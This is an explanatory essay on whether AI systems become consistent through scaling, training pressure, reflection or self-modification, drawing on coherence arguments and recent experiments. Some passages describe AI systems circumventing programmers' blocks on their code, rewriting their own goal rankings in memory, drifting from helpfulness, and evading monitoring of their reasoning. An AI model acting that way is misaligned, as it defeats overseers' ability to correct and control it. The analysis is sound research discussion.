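# Whether scaling, reasoning training and reflection lead AI systems to repair their own inconsistencies

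## What counts as an inconsistency, and four ways it could disappear

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it. The answers a model gives are not always consistent with one another. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) gave moral dilemmas to gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. In each dilemma, a runaway car must hit one of two people, and the model picks which. The model tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but it strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete. No ranking of the three people yields all three choices.

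A model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so a single such circle could be an accident. Chawla and colleagues therefore asked about every pair among 50 characters repeatedly, in four wordings and both orders, and calculated how much disorder a single ranking plus random noise could produce. Under such a ranking, if the athlete beats the executive at least half the time and the executive beats the old woman at least half the time, the athlete must beat the old woman at least as often as the larger of those two rates. The model's choices broke this rule by more than random noise could explain, even when the wording and order were held fixed.

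Researchers disagree about what happens to inconsistencies as AI systems become more capable. Some think a capable agent will notice and remove them. Others expect consistency only where training penalizes inconsistency, and a third group thinks capability can grow without consistency.

### Five kinds of inconsistency

A system is inconsistent when two or more of its answers, choices or actions cannot all fit a single set of beliefs or a single ranking of options. Changing one's mind does not count. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) treats two claims as a contradiction only if they concern the same thing under the same conditions and the model has withdrawn neither. A model that derives x = 3, checks it by substitution and then gives x = 5 as its final answer meets that standard. Coherence is the absence of inconsistency across a stated set of questions or choices, so it is always relative to a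 particular test.

The athlete, the executive and the old woman form a preference cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A. The usual argument against cycles involves trade. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* imagines a diner who prefers onions to pineapple on pizza, pineapple to mushrooms, and mushrooms to onions. If every swap costs a penny (in the essay only the first one does), a diner holding a mushroom slice will pay a penny to swap it for pineapple, another to swap the pineapple for onion, and a third to swap the onion for mushroom again. The same preferences allow the diner to keep trading, and after a hundred rounds the diner is $3.00 poorer and still holds a mushroom slice. Philosophers call this a money pump.

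Any of the six orderings of the three toppings would stop the loss, and the argument gives no reason to prefer one over another. Some writers also infer that a capable agent would want to repair the cycle. But the money pump works only if a system acts on its preferences, keeps them fixed from trade to trade and meets someone offering the right swaps, so a model loses no money by answering a questionnaire.

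A reversal is a different fault, in which a model changes its choice when only the order or wording of the options has changed. For example, a model might pick honesty over pride when honesty is listed first, but pride over honesty when pride is listed first. Yazan (2026), in *The Assistant's Ideal Self*, asked four models which of two qualities a future update should improve, and showed all 496 pairs in both orders. With written reasoning switched off, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-27B reversed their choice on nearly half of the pairs that drew a definite choice. To test wording, Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, gave three small open models variants of the same moral scenario under a single ethical doctrine, and found contradictions in up to 78% of the pairs of answers they compared. This worst-case figure probably overstates the effect of wording,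 because the variants also shifted the moral tension slightly, which can justify a different answer.

Probabilities can also fail to add up. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) had models forecast the next day's return on a stock, with each question in a separate session. In one particularly bad set of answers, a model gave a 40.00% chance of a fall of up to one standard deviation, a 38.33% chance of a rise of less than one, and an 81.67% chance of either, although the first two sum to 78.33%. At those odds, a bettor can buy a third of a one-dollar bet on each of the two outcomes for about 26.1 cents in total, and sell a third of a one-dollar bet on either happening for about 27.2 cents. The payouts cancel whatever the stock does, so the bettor keeps 1.1 cents. Such a set of bets is called a Dutch book, and it is the money pump's counterpart for beliefs. Small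 details in the request made the faults worse. For example, GPT-OSS-120B became measurably less coherent when the request mentioned that its sender had drunk coffee that morning.

A model can also give different answers to the same question, naming one winner today and the other tomorrow. Some of this is expected, because the software that runs a model usually picks each next word partly at random. But this variation can be small even when the model contradicts itself in other ways. The replay test in *JEV versus LLMs* (2026) resent 493 requests to Jev, a model that returns choices with probabilities attached, and got the same winner in 98.6% of cases. Swapping the order of the options changed the winner in 8.5% to 8.8% of cases. Andrews and Sarkar got identical answers on all five attempts for 95% of their questions to GPT-OSS-120B, and averaging the attempts removed only a little of the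 incoherence.

*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) measures the two problems separately. Potash asked models directly for the probability of an event. He also asked how likely each hidden cause was and how likely the event was given that cause, from which the same probability can be calculated. He worded some of these items in three ways. GLM 5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash showed the same average gap between the direct and calculated figures, 0.26 on a log-odds scale, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near one half. After he subtracted the variation between wordings, GLM's gap fell to 0.11, with a margin of error that includes zero, while Gemini's was 0.28, with a margin that excludes zero. Asking several times and averaging the answers would therefore help with GLM's inconsistency but would not remove Gemini's.

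The remaining kind of inconsistency is a mismatch between how a model describes its behaviour and how it behaves, as when a model states that it would refuse a certain request and then carries it out. Pres, Li and colleagues (2026), who argue in *Position* that developers should train for consistency directly, also include cases where a model writes in its chain of reasoning that one factor is decisive, but changing that factor does not change the answer.

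Doing well on one of these tests does not mean doing well on the others. The models in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) rarely produced cycles when choosing between investments, but the paper distinguishes this from being unaffected by economically irrelevant features of the menu. Results also depend on how the answer is obtained. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), the sum of Qwen3.8-27B's probabilities for a statement and its negation differed from one by 0.122 on average when the model wrote the probabilities out, and by 0.293 when the experimenters took them from its internal scores for the first word of the answer. The number of questions can matter too. On the measure that Andrews and Sarkar use, adding questions can raise a model's incoherence but never lower it.

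### How training shapes a model

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, billions of numbers that determine its output for a given input. Most of this learning happens during pretraining, when a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text and has it predict each next token (a word or part of a word). A formula called the loss measures how wrong each prediction was. The program then uses calculus to find the direction in which a small change to each weight would reduce the loss, and moves all the weights slightly in those directions. This step is called a gradient update, and pretraining repeats it a great many times. Scale refers to the number of weights, the amount of text and the amount of computation used.

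Post-training applies further gradient updates on narrower material. Developers train the model to imitate sample conversations, or they use reinforcement learning, in which they score the model's answers with a reward and make high-scoring answers more likely. In reasoning training, the model writes out a chain of reasoning before it answers, and the reward depends on whether the final answer is correct.

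Training pressure is the effect of a loss or reward on the weights in these updates. Pres and colleagues point out that most of this pressure applies to one answer at a time, so two answers can each score well and still conflict. Chawla and colleagues note that pretraining text comes from millions of authors with incompatible values, and that post-training pools feedback from many annotators. They suspect that a model's preference cycles arise because different choices follow different orderings, each consistent on its own.

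A model's weights normally stay fixed after training, but its context changes from one use to the next. The context is the text the model can read when it answers. It includes the conversation so far, the model's own reasoning and often a system prompt, which is a set of stored instructions placed at the start of every conversation.

### Four routes to consistency

An inconsistency can disappear in at least four ways, which differ in what changes and in who or what selects the change.

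| Route | What changes | What selects the change |
|---|---|---|
| By-product of accuracy | Weights | A training procedure that compares each answer with a correct one |
| Consistency penalty | Weights | A training procedure that compares the model's answers with one another |
| Reflection | Text in the current context | The model, usually because a user or developer asked for a review |
| Lasting self-modification | Stored instructions, memory, training data or weights | The model, with tools that people gave it |

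Suppose a model is trained on a thousand differently worded sentences that state the population of Chicago. Each update pushes one prediction towards the true figure. No update compares two predictions, but they end up agreeing because they all move to the same number. Pres and colleagues accept that this by-product consistency can emerge at scale, provided the world behind the data is regular enough, the model flexible enough and the data broad enough. The process is much weaker where there is no correct answer, such as when judging which of two jokes is funnier.

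A developer can use a consistency penalty without knowing the correct answer. The developer specifies a relation that two answers should satisfy, such as giving the same reply to a question and its paraphrase, and the loss or reward penalizes the model whenever its outputs break that relation. LawZero, an AI safety organisation, has designed a system called Scientist AI along these lines. According to Potash, its training objective penalizes inconsistent probabilities among possible explanations of the data. If the penalty is used alone, a model can avoid it by replying "I cannot say" to everything, so Pres and colleagues want ordinary training for helpfulness to run alongside it.

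In reflection, the model rereads its earlier answers, finds that two of them conflict and withdraws one, all without changing its weights. Self-Refine, which *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) cites as a forerunner, runs a loop of this type in which a model drafts an answer, criticizes it and rewrites it. The correction lasts only as long as the text remains in context, so the inconsistency can return in a new conversation. Training pressure can still contribute to such a correction, since earlier training may have rewarded the model for checking its work.

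In lasting self-modification, a model makes a change to itself that outlives the conversation. Stroganov gave six models an empty system prompt and tools to rewrite it, try out the draft in test conversations, and then either commit the new version or declare the work finished. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) let a model with 27 billion weights read its own weights and write new values into them, and blocked the software from computing gradients. So a model's weights can change without a training procedure selecting the change. Self-modification counts as self-repair only if the system acts because it has noticed an inconsistency and wants it gone. Stroganov told the models to improve themselves or make themselves happier, or gave them no goal, while Fan and colleagues asked their model to lose fewer answers to a diagnosed failure.

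Some cases don't fit neatly into one category in the table. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) observes that a system's creator may be the one who detects an incoherence and acts on it. If a company spots a contradiction in its chatbot and penalises it in the next training run, the contradiction may well disappear, but the chatbot did not repair it. Training that uses a model's grades of its own outputs as the reward is harder to classify, because the model judges the outputs, but the developers decide to use its judgements and gradient updates change the model.

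A rise in measured consistency does not show what caused it. Suppose one version of a chatbot contradicts itself on 20 of 100 test pairs and the next version on 5. The new version may have improved because it knows more facts, because its developers added a penalty for contradictions, because it now checks its answers before giving them, or because it follows a stored instruction to do so, perhaps one it wrote itself. The score can even improve with no change to the model. When Andrews and Sarkar put all fourteen of their questions about a stock to GPT-OSS-120B in a single request, its incoherence fell almost to the level that rounding alone would produce. Among the seven models Potash tested, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 were the most coherent, with direct answers that differed by only 1.5 and 1.9 percentage points on average from the figures their own component answers implied. Potash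 assumes that none of the seven received training like LawZero's, but companies seldom publish their full training recipes, and the scores cannot show whether any of the models had such training.

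## The view that capable agents repair themselves

The idea that an AI system would remove its own inconsistencies goes back at least to Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist whose company was trying to build self-improving software. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), he argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that operate unless something explicitly counteracts them. Among other things, such systems would tend to improve themselves, express their goals as a utility function, and act roughly as a rational economic agent would.

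A utility function gives each outcome a number that measures how desirable it is. To maximize expected utility, an agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome of an action by its probability, adds up the results, and takes the action with the highest total. If utility were money, a coin toss that pays £6 for heads and costs £2 for tails would be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 2, or £2.

Omohundro explained the reasoning in a talk on the paper, later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Any change that makes a goal-seeking system faster or better at learning benefits it for the rest of its existence, so the system has a strong reason to make such changes. But a change that accidentally altered its goals would do damage for just as long, so it also has reason to study itself and make its goals explicit before changing anything. He expects it to remove preference cycles, among other faults, because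 they can waste its time and energy even when nobody is exploiting them.

Animals have faults like this too. In an earlier talk, *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk* (2007), Omohundro described a bird that attacked its own reflection in his car's bumper every day for a month. If the species had evolved among shiny bumpers, birds that ignored them would have left more offspring. But evolution only removes faults that the environment exposes, and markets only put pressure on faults that competitors are exploiting. A system that examines its own design can look for faults that nobody has exploited yet. Omohundro therefore expected self-improvement to turn systems of every kind into rational economic agents. He added in the later talk, however, that a system would remove its irrationalities only "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

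Yudkowsky's example of the pizza diner shows that some choices are self-defeating. To predict AI behavior from it, we must also assume that a capable agent will stop making such choices.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares predict that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, since a smarter agent can reach almost any goal more easily. Their argument, which doesn't use money pumps, appears in *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think that if two of an AI's drives conflict, it will have to resolve the conflict when it reflects on itself. But they expect it to fix whatever *it* regards as a flaw, using whatever other drives govern it while it reflects, much as a serial killer can become more disciplined without becoming kinder.

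Katja Grace, the lead researcher at AI Impacts, made a weaker claim in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She argued that inconsistency creates incentives that can act in three places. An agent may have reason to reform its own preferences, the people or selection processes that produce agents may favour coherent ones, and coherent agents may outcompete incoherent ones. Only the first of these is self-repair.

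### The argument step by step

These writers differ in emphasis, but the case for self-repair can take the following form:

1. Inconsistency costs the agent something it values.
2. The agent can detect the inconsistency and its cost.
3. The agent can change whatever produces the inconsistency.
4. The change is worth its price.
5. Therefore the agent changes towards coherence.

Whether each premise is true depends on the system. A thermostat satisfies none of them, while a future AI that can read and redesign its own mind might satisfy them all. People mostly disagree about how many systems in between would satisfy the premises, and for how many of their inconsistencies.

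### Whether inconsistency costs anything

Grace's essay was a reply to Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, who had pointed out that any behaviour maximizes some utility function. For example, a robot that lies on the ground and twitches perfectly maximizes a function that assigns 1 to whatever the robot does in each exact situation and 0 to everything else. An apparent money pump can be explained in the same way. Someone who pays to fly to Paris and back ends up where they started with less money, but they wanted the trip. So a proof that an agent maximizes expected utility doesn't, by itself, rule out any behaviour.

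Grace accepts this as a point of logic but thinks it misses what matters for prediction. An observer who can invent preferences that fit the behaviour hasn't shown that the agent has those preferences. She imagines a bot that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership with morning classes, and then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evening. The user now pays $6 a week for a membership with classes they cannot attend. The bot may have wanted exactly this sequence of purchases, but if it wants its user to have a good membership and more money, and weighs these inconsistently from one offer to the next, it has lost something by its own standards and has a reason to change.

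This reply depends on there being a fact about what the bot actually wants. Grace illustrates the idea with two parked cars. The couple in one are happy to sit there, while the couple in the other cannot agree on whether to go to the mountains or the sea, and will probably drive off once they settle the argument. Those who side with Shah, among whom Grace counts Richard Ngo, can object that nobody knows what the equivalent of the two passengers would be inside an AI. Grace suggests in a footnote that something might count as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. But this also defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's point applies to it too. If this objection is right, the claim that an AI "has reason to become coherent" has no clear meaning yet for real systems, whatever theorems hold for idealized ones.

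The objection is a good reason to distrust arguments that move quickly from theorems to conclusions about machines. It seems less damaging in particular cases, because we can often limit what a system could plausibly care about. If the gym bot would choose the original $5 membership over the final $6 one whenever someone offered it both, in many different conversations, then the hypothesis that it values this exact sequence of purchases becomes very implausible, and it is simpler to say that it made a bad deal.

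A separate problem is that some systems may not want anything. A medical program that looks up symptoms in a vast table could be extremely useful without caring about any outcome, and no theorem about preferences shows that greater intelligence would make it care. But the coherence arguments can explain how a system with weak or conflicting goals might come to pursue them more consistently. Grace seems to agree. In the page she wrote for AI Impacts two weeks after her essay, the pressure towards coherence applies only to systems that already have some minimal level of goal-directedness. The coherence arguments don't show whether a language model has that much.

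Even for an agent with clear preferences, not every departure from expected utility produces a loss. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, examined the four conditions that together guarantee that an agent acts as if it maximizes expected utility:

- Completeness: for any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, it likes A at least as much as C.
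- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it still does when each is mixed with the same chance of some third option.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, it will give up B for a gamble between A and C when the chance of A is high enough, and will keep B when the chance of C is high enough.

Adam Bales, a philosopher, found no argument showing that an agent which violates continuity can be led into a certain loss. The closest case is an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10% risk of a bad outcome, and the same penny to avoid a 0.01% risk or any smaller one. This looks odd, but the agent does get a lower risk for its penny. Completeness is also disputed, although Bales suspects that the exploitation argument for it works when the aim is to model an AI's behaviour.

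Bales concludes that the argument that AI systems will maximize expected utility fails as usually stated. This does less to weaken the claim that agents will remove their preference cycles, which violate transitivity and can lead to a guaranteed loss. An agent might have good reason to remove its cycles without having a comparable reason to maximize expected utility.

### Finding and changing the fault

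An agent can't detect a cycle in its preferences from any single choice. To be sure it has none among 50 options, the number of characters that Chawla and colleagues used in their dilemmas, it has to know what it would choose for all 1,225 pairs. For 1,000 options, there are 499,500 pairs. AI Impacts also notes that an entity's preferences may be poorly defined or hard for it to access, which makes it difficult to detect a logical relationship among all of them. A language model may also miss a cycle because it makes the conflicting choices in separate conversations and never processes them together.

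Omohundro expects self-improving systems to overcome such obstacles because they have so much to gain from understanding themselves. He is equally confident that they will find a way to change themselves, even if programmers block access to their code. He thinks a system will treat the barrier as another problem to solve, perhaps by building a second agent to run the improved computations. The printed version of his paper, Omohundro (2008), compares this to human self-improvement. People can barely alter how their minds work at a basic level, but they have invented cognitive behavioural therapy and hypnosis.

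Yudkowsky and Soares are more cautious about current systems. They write on the If Anyone Builds It page that today's AIs understand their own weights no better than we understand our neurons. The experiment by Fan and colleagues, in which a model wrote new values into its weights, suggests that access to the weights is becoming less of an obstacle. But a model that can change its weights may still not know which of the billions of them produce a contradiction.

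An agent can also stop losing money without becoming coherent. Suppose the pizza diner adopts the rule "never swap back to a topping I have already had today". Starting with mushroom, they might pay a penny to swap to pineapple and another to swap to onion, but they would then refuse to go back to mushroom, so the rule limits their loss to two cents. Their preferences haven't changed, though, and the cycle would still show up in a questionnaire. If adopting such a rule is easier than revising its preferences, an agent that cares only about the loss will often choose the rule.

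### When repair costs more than the fault

Suppose that a choice has a probability *p* of hiding an inconsistency, that the choice will come up *n* times, and that a hidden inconsistency costs the agent *L* each time. Leaving it alone has an expected cost of *p* × *n* × *L*. If checking the choice and repairing any fault costs *C*, the agent should bother only when

*p* × *n* × *L* > *C*.

An agent that buys supplies for a large company might choose among three rival brands for each of 10,000 kinds of product. For each kind, its preferences have a 5% chance of being circular, so it starts with about 500 cycles. Where there is a cycle, the agent wastes an average of 10 cents per purchase exchanging one brand for another. Checking one kind of product, and repairing any cycle found, costs 30 cents in computation.

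Some products are much more common than others. Suppose the company will buy the most common kind 6,000 times, the second most common 3,000 times, the third 2,000 times, and so on, with 6,000/*k* purchases of the *k*-th. The expected loss from leaving the *k*-th kind unchecked is then 0.05 × 6,000/*k* × $0.10, or $30/*k*. For printer paper, the most common product, the expected loss is $30, so a 30-cent check is clearly worth making. For the hundredth product, the expected loss equals the 30-cent cost of the check, and for products rarer than that, checking costs more than it saves.

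| | Kinds of product | Expected cycles | Expected loss if unchecked | Cost of checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worth checking | 100 | 5 | $156 | $30 |
| Not worth checking | 9,900 | 495 | $138 | $2,970 |

The agent therefore sensibly checks 100 kinds of product and stops. This removes more than half of its expected losses but only about 1% of its cycles. A researcher who tested all 10,000 kinds equally would see almost no improvement, even though the agent had done what the self-repair view predicts.

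Cheaper computation would help, but it wouldn't remove every cycle. If a check cost 3 cents, the agent would check 1,000 kinds of product and avoid about three quarters of its original expected losses, but about 450 cycles would remain. Adversaries could change the calculation more. A dishonest supplier who discovered a cycle among brands of an obscure type of hinge could exploit it thousands of times, making *n* large for a product the company hardly ever needs. Omohundro relies on this kind of pressure when he says that other agents have an incentive to find irrationalities. Even then, it may be cheaper for the agent to watch for unusual losses than to inspect everything in advance.

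The numbers are invented, and a different distribution of purchases would change where the agent stops. Whatever the numbers, the agent first repairs the inconsistencies that cost it most, and it can stop while most of the others remain. Omohundro later gave such limits more attention. In a 2011 talk abstract on the website of his company, Self-Aware Systems, he wrote that fully rational minds need too much computation to run on existing computers. He proposed to study limited minds that a fully rational mind has designed or adapted, and expected them to show many of the same drives.

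### Whether an inconsistent agent would want to change

Even if all four premises hold, the agent might not change, because it also has to treat the loss as a reason to change. AI Impacts makes this a separate condition. An agent that has paid for a series of exchanges that left it where it started could conclude that its preferences are faulty. It could also conclude that losing the money was fine, since it wanted every exchange. Grace says in a footnote that she isn't sure a truly incoherent creature should, by its own standards, want to reform.

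The puzzle is clearer with an agent that assigns two values to the same thing. Suppose it is indifferent between a concert ticket and $10, and also between the ticket and $20. It will give up $20 for the ticket and then give up the ticket for $10. It is now $10 poorer, but by its own valuations neither trade left it worse off. After a hundred rounds, it has lost $1,000 without making a trade it objected to. It is also indifferent to making these trades in reverse, so it would place no value on the $1,000 it gained that way.

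Suppose someone offers this agent a repair that will make its valuations consistent, for $50. The repair is a bargain according to one chain of the agent's valuations, but according to another, paying $50 to become less consistent is just as good. In logic, any statement can be derived from a contradiction. Similarly, the agent can use its contradictory valuations to justify any choice, including staying as it is.

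People don't seem to behave like this. Someone who would pay $10 for a ticket on Monday and $20 on Tuesday doesn't conclude that all sums of money are equally good, and will usually be annoyed to learn that they have been trading in circles. Grace guesses that in practice incoherent creatures often do want to reform. If so, something other than the conflicting valuations must lead them to it, such as a dislike of waste or a habit of checking their reasoning. An AI would need something similar, and if it got this from training, then training is partly responsible for the repair.

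Grace expects agents that make their preferences consistent to resemble their former selves. If an agent is indifferent to trading anywhere from ten to fifteen blue balls for a red one, it is more likely to settle on twelve than to develop an unrelated passion. She also expects these agents to pursue their goals more forcefully on average, because they would waste less effort working against themselves. These expectations fit agents with small inconsistencies better than agents with deep conflicts, because resolving a conflict between two major goals could mean abandoning one of them.

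### How a language-model agent might do it

An agent built on a language model could go through the steps of the argument in ordinary written reasoning. For example, a company might give such an agent a month-long project and a memory file that it can read and edit. To do well, the agent has to divide its work into subgoals and keep checking whether each one still serves the larger goal. If it is spending hours fixing a report that nobody needs, it should notice and stop.

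The agent could also ask why it is doing the project. It is doing it because a user asked, and it does what users ask because its training gave it a tendency to follow instructions. Training also gave it tendencies to be honest, avoid harm and complete tasks, but may never have ranked these tendencies by importance. Once the agent sees that two of them conflict, or compete for the same limited time, it has a practical reason to rank them. If it writes the ranking in its memory file, later sessions will start from that ranking, so the agent will have made a lasting change to itself without changing its weights.

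Training on tasks could prevent this, because it penalizes an agent for abandoning its task and so discourages it from reinterpreting its goals. But this pressure weakens once such behaviour becomes rare in training, and it may not be enough in situations that training never included. Developers could also penalize reasoning about top-level goals, or monitor the agent's written reasoning for it. This would be hard to do without harming useful abilities, because the agent needs to think carefully about subgoals and what its users mean.

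The new ranking might also fail to control the agent's behaviour. A person who decides that thirst is pointless will still be thirsty, although hunger strikers show that a goal reached by reasoning can sometimes override a basic drive. Similarly, a model might write "honesty comes before finishing the task" and then behave as it did before. Reflection would then have added an inconsistency between what the agent says and what it does.

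Even if the agent succeeded, its developers might not like the result. To decide what it really values, the agent might consider situations very unlike those in its training, such as having much more power or no users at all. An agent that had been reliably helpful could conclude that it had only ever valued helpfulness as a means to something else. Each step is plausible for an agent with good reasoning and a lasting memory, but there are many steps, and an agent could do a great deal of useful work without ever completing them all.

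### How strong the force would be

The claim that some force pushes agents towards coherence is much weaker than the claim that capable agents will become coherent. Omohundro made the stronger claim in 2008, predicting that almost every sufficiently powerful AI system would converge on the same architecture through learning and self-improvement. He allowed for exceptions where designers deliberately counteract a drive or where the disadvantages are too great. In an article on the Self-Aware Systems site, he called the drives economic, meaning that a system can act against them but will be worse off if it does.

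Yudkowsky and Soares also expect AIs to repair themselves, but only once they can change themselves freely. On the If Anyone Builds It page, they guess that the AIs of 2025 probably didn't yet have a real preference to be different. When they asked the free version of ChatGPT how it would like to be different, it said it wanted better memory across conversations, but they give such answers little weight because chatbots will also say that they are hungry.

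Grace argues only that the force exists. She writes that nobody knows how strong it is, and the AI Impacts page allows that it may often be too weak to matter. Her main evidence that it is weak is that many people still answer the Allais paradox, a well-known pair of questions about lotteries, in ways that no utility function can fit, even though incentives for coherence could have acted on humans for hundreds of thousands of years. She doesn't treat this as decisive, because computers have quickly done things that took humans that long, and because a little hypocrisy may have helped our ancestors get along.

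Bales considers a version of the argument in which the pressure toward coherence comes from developers. They will probably work hard to make advanced AI competent, and an AI that others can easily exploit is less competent. This could produce coherent systems even if no AI ever noticed or cared about its own contradictions.

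## The view that consistency comes only from training pressure

If pressure from developers can make an AI coherent, the AI may never need to notice its own contradictions. Some researchers go further and treat training pressure as the only source of consistency. In the strict form of this view, a model becomes consistent on a set of questions only if training penalized inconsistency on them. Training can do this directly, or indirectly by penalizing wrong answers, since every factual contradiction includes at least one. In the weaker form, consistency appears mainly where training penalizes inconsistency, but may spread to similar questions.

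*Self-CTRL* (Pres, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) comes close to the strict form of this view. It states that self-consistency does not generally emerge from standard training, and that preventing inconsistencies requires comparing a model's outputs across prompts. A position paper by Pres and an overlapping group of colleagues is more cautious. It accepts that consistency can emerge as a by-product of accuracy, but points out that developers have nearly run out of easily obtained text, while models still contradict themselves and change their answers to please users.

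The two forms make different predictions. Suppose a developer trains a model until its probabilities for football results are consistent. According to the strict form, its probabilities for election results should be as inconsistent as before. According to the weaker form, they might improve a little. A large improvement on elections would count against the strict form, but it wouldn't show that the model had noticed and corrected its own contradictions, because training might have taught it a more general habit than the developer intended.

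### What an ordinary loss rewards

Suppose an event A happens 60% of the time. In separate conversations, a model gives A a probability of 0.7 and not-A a probability of 0.5. These add up to 1.2 instead of 1, so the model is incoherent.

A common way to score such answers is the log loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what actually happened. If the model says 0.7 and A happens, it loses −ln 0.7, or about 0.357. If A doesn't happen, it loses −ln 0.3, or about 1.204. Its expected loss on the first question is therefore

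0.6 × 0.357 + 0.4 × 1.204 ≈ 0.696.

On the second question, an answer of 0.5 loses about 0.693 whatever happens, so the total is 1.389. The same calculation gives the cost of other pairs of answers:

| Probability of A | Probability of not-A | Sum | Expected total loss | Excess over the best pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.346 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.389 | 0.04 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 1.969 | 0.62 |

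The pair 0.9 and 0.1 is coherent, but its excess loss is almost fifteen times that of the incoherent pair. Training with this loss would favor the model that gives the incoherent pair, because its answers are closer to the truth.

The gradient updates follow the same pattern. If *p* is the model's probability for A, the slope of its expected loss on the first question is (*p* − 0.6) / (*p*(1 − *p*)). This is positive when *p* is above 0.6 and negative when it is below, so updates push *p* towards 0.6 from either side. The formula doesn't include the model's answer to the second question, which separate updates push towards 0.4 in the same way. When both answers reach these values, they add up to one, even though no update was calculated from both.

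Ordinary training can even create an inconsistency. Suppose the model starts with coherent probabilities of 0.7 for A and 0.3 for not-A, and its training data contains many questions about A but hardly any about not-A. Updates will move the probability of A to 0.6 and may leave that of not-A at 0.3. The model is now more accurate, but its probabilities add up to 0.9 rather than 1.

In this example, the two answers change independently. In a real model the same weights produce both, so an update on one question usually shifts the other. If the model represents "A" and "not-A" as two sides of one fact, correcting one answer may correct the other without extra training. Much of the disagreement about training pressure is about how often this happens.

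The log loss also penalizes incoherence in one sense. Giving A a probability of 0.6 and not-A 0.4 scores better than giving them 0.7 and 0.5, whether or not A happens. If A happens, the losses are 1.02 and 1.05, and if it doesn't, they are 1.83 and 1.90. For any incoherent pair like this, some coherent pair does better in both cases. An agent that understood this would have a reason to revise its answers even if it had no idea how likely A was. But a gradient update moves each answer towards the outcomes in the data rather than directly towards the better pair, so the answers become coherent only if the data covers both questions well enough.

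### When the training data goes in circles

Questions of taste or value may have no correct answer for the model's choices to converge on. Suppose a company wants its chatbot to handle complaints the way its staff would. It asks three annotators to compare three possible replies: an apology, a refund and a voucher.

- Ana prefers the apology to the refund and the refund to the voucher.
- Ben prefers the refund to the voucher and the voucher to the apology.
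- Chloe prefers the voucher to the apology and the apology to the refund.

Each of the three annotators has a consistent ranking, but two prefer the apology to the refund, two prefer the refund to the voucher, and two prefer the voucher to the apology. The majority preference is therefore circular, a problem voting theorists have studied since the eighteenth century.

If the company trains a model to predict which reply an annotator will choose from each pair, the model does best by always giving the majority's choice a probability of two thirds. These predictions form a preference cycle, with an average log loss of about 0.637 per comparison. A model that had to give each reply a single score would do best by scoring all three equally, for a loss of 0.693. So the training pressure here favours the cycle over coherence. This fits Chawla and colleagues' suggestion that models absorb several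 conflicting orderings from their training data.

Developers often use annotators' choices in another way, by training a reward model that gives each reply a single numerical score, then training the chatbot to write replies that score highly. No set of scores can match the annotators' preferences for the apology over the refund, the refund over the voucher and the voucher over the apology. With equal amounts of data on each pair, the best-fitting reward model gives all three replies the same score. The annotators' cycle disappears because the scores can't represent it, even though training included no penalty for cycles.

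The ranking that replaces a cycle may have little to do with anyone's values. Suppose the company asks annotators to compare the apology with the refund twice as often as either of the other pairs, and they answer as before. This imbalance makes the best-fitting scores put the apology first, the voucher second and the refund third. None of the annotators holds this ranking, and the majority disagrees with it on two of the three pairs.

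Even this coherence is a property of the reward model, and the chatbot may not acquire it. The chatbot learns to write replies that score well. Saying which of two replies it prefers is a different task, and the chatbot may do it using patterns from pretraining that still contain the cycle.

### Habits tied to contexts

Some AI safety researchers explain the values of trained systems in a similar way, in an account often called shard theory. On this account, each reward strengthens whatever internal processing led to the rewarded action, in situations like the one where it happened. Many rewards produce a collection of habits, each active only in some contexts, rather than a list of goals that the system pursues.

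For example, suppose training rewards a chatbot for short answers to questions about code and for long, gentle answers to people in distress. It learns two habits with different triggers, and it may never have had to weigh brevity against kindness. If someone asks which of the two it values more, the answer may come from a third habit, which training produced for questions about the chatbot itself. It would then be unsurprising if what the chatbot claims didn't match what it does.

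The habits conflict only when something triggers both, as when a programmer asks for help with a bug on the night before a funeral. Rewards will determine which habit the model follows if such messages are common in training, but the result may depend on small details of the message if they are rare. So if this view is right, a model will be most consistent in the kinds of situation where its habits often conflicted during training.

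An AI system can behave differently in different contexts and still be consistent. A single ranking can place short answers higher for questions about code and long ones higher for questions about grief. A system is inconsistent when its choice changes with something that shouldn't matter, such as which option comes first.

If this account is right, Omohundro's picture of a system that inspects its goals and makes them consistent doesn't fit a trained model very well, because the model may have no such set of goals to inspect. But the account doesn't rule out self-repair. Training could reward a broad habit of checking for contradictions, which might operate in situations that training never covered. The model would then repair itself, although the tendency came from training. Only experiments can settle whether such habits are broad or narrow.

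### Adding a penalty for disagreement

The position paper by Pres and colleagues sets out a general way to train for consistency directly. The developer chooses a group of related questions and a function *φ* that scores the model's answers to them jointly. For instance, *φ* might be 0 if the answers are consistent and −1 if they aren't. Training then adjusts the weights to maximize

*L* + *λ* × (average value of *φ*),

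where *L* is an ordinary training objective, which scores each answer separately, and *λ* is a number that sets how much consistency matters compared with *L*. If *λ* is zero, this is ordinary training.

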